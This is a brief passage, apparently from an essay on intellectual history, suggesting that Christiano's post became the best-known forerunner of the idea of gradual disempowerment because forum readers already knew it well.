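A likely reason for the difference is that Christiano's post was already better known, so forum readers looking for an earlier version of the idea thought of it first. Philosophers who didn't read the forums had no such example in mind. If this is right, the post's early fame helped make it the best-known forerunner of gradual disempowerment.
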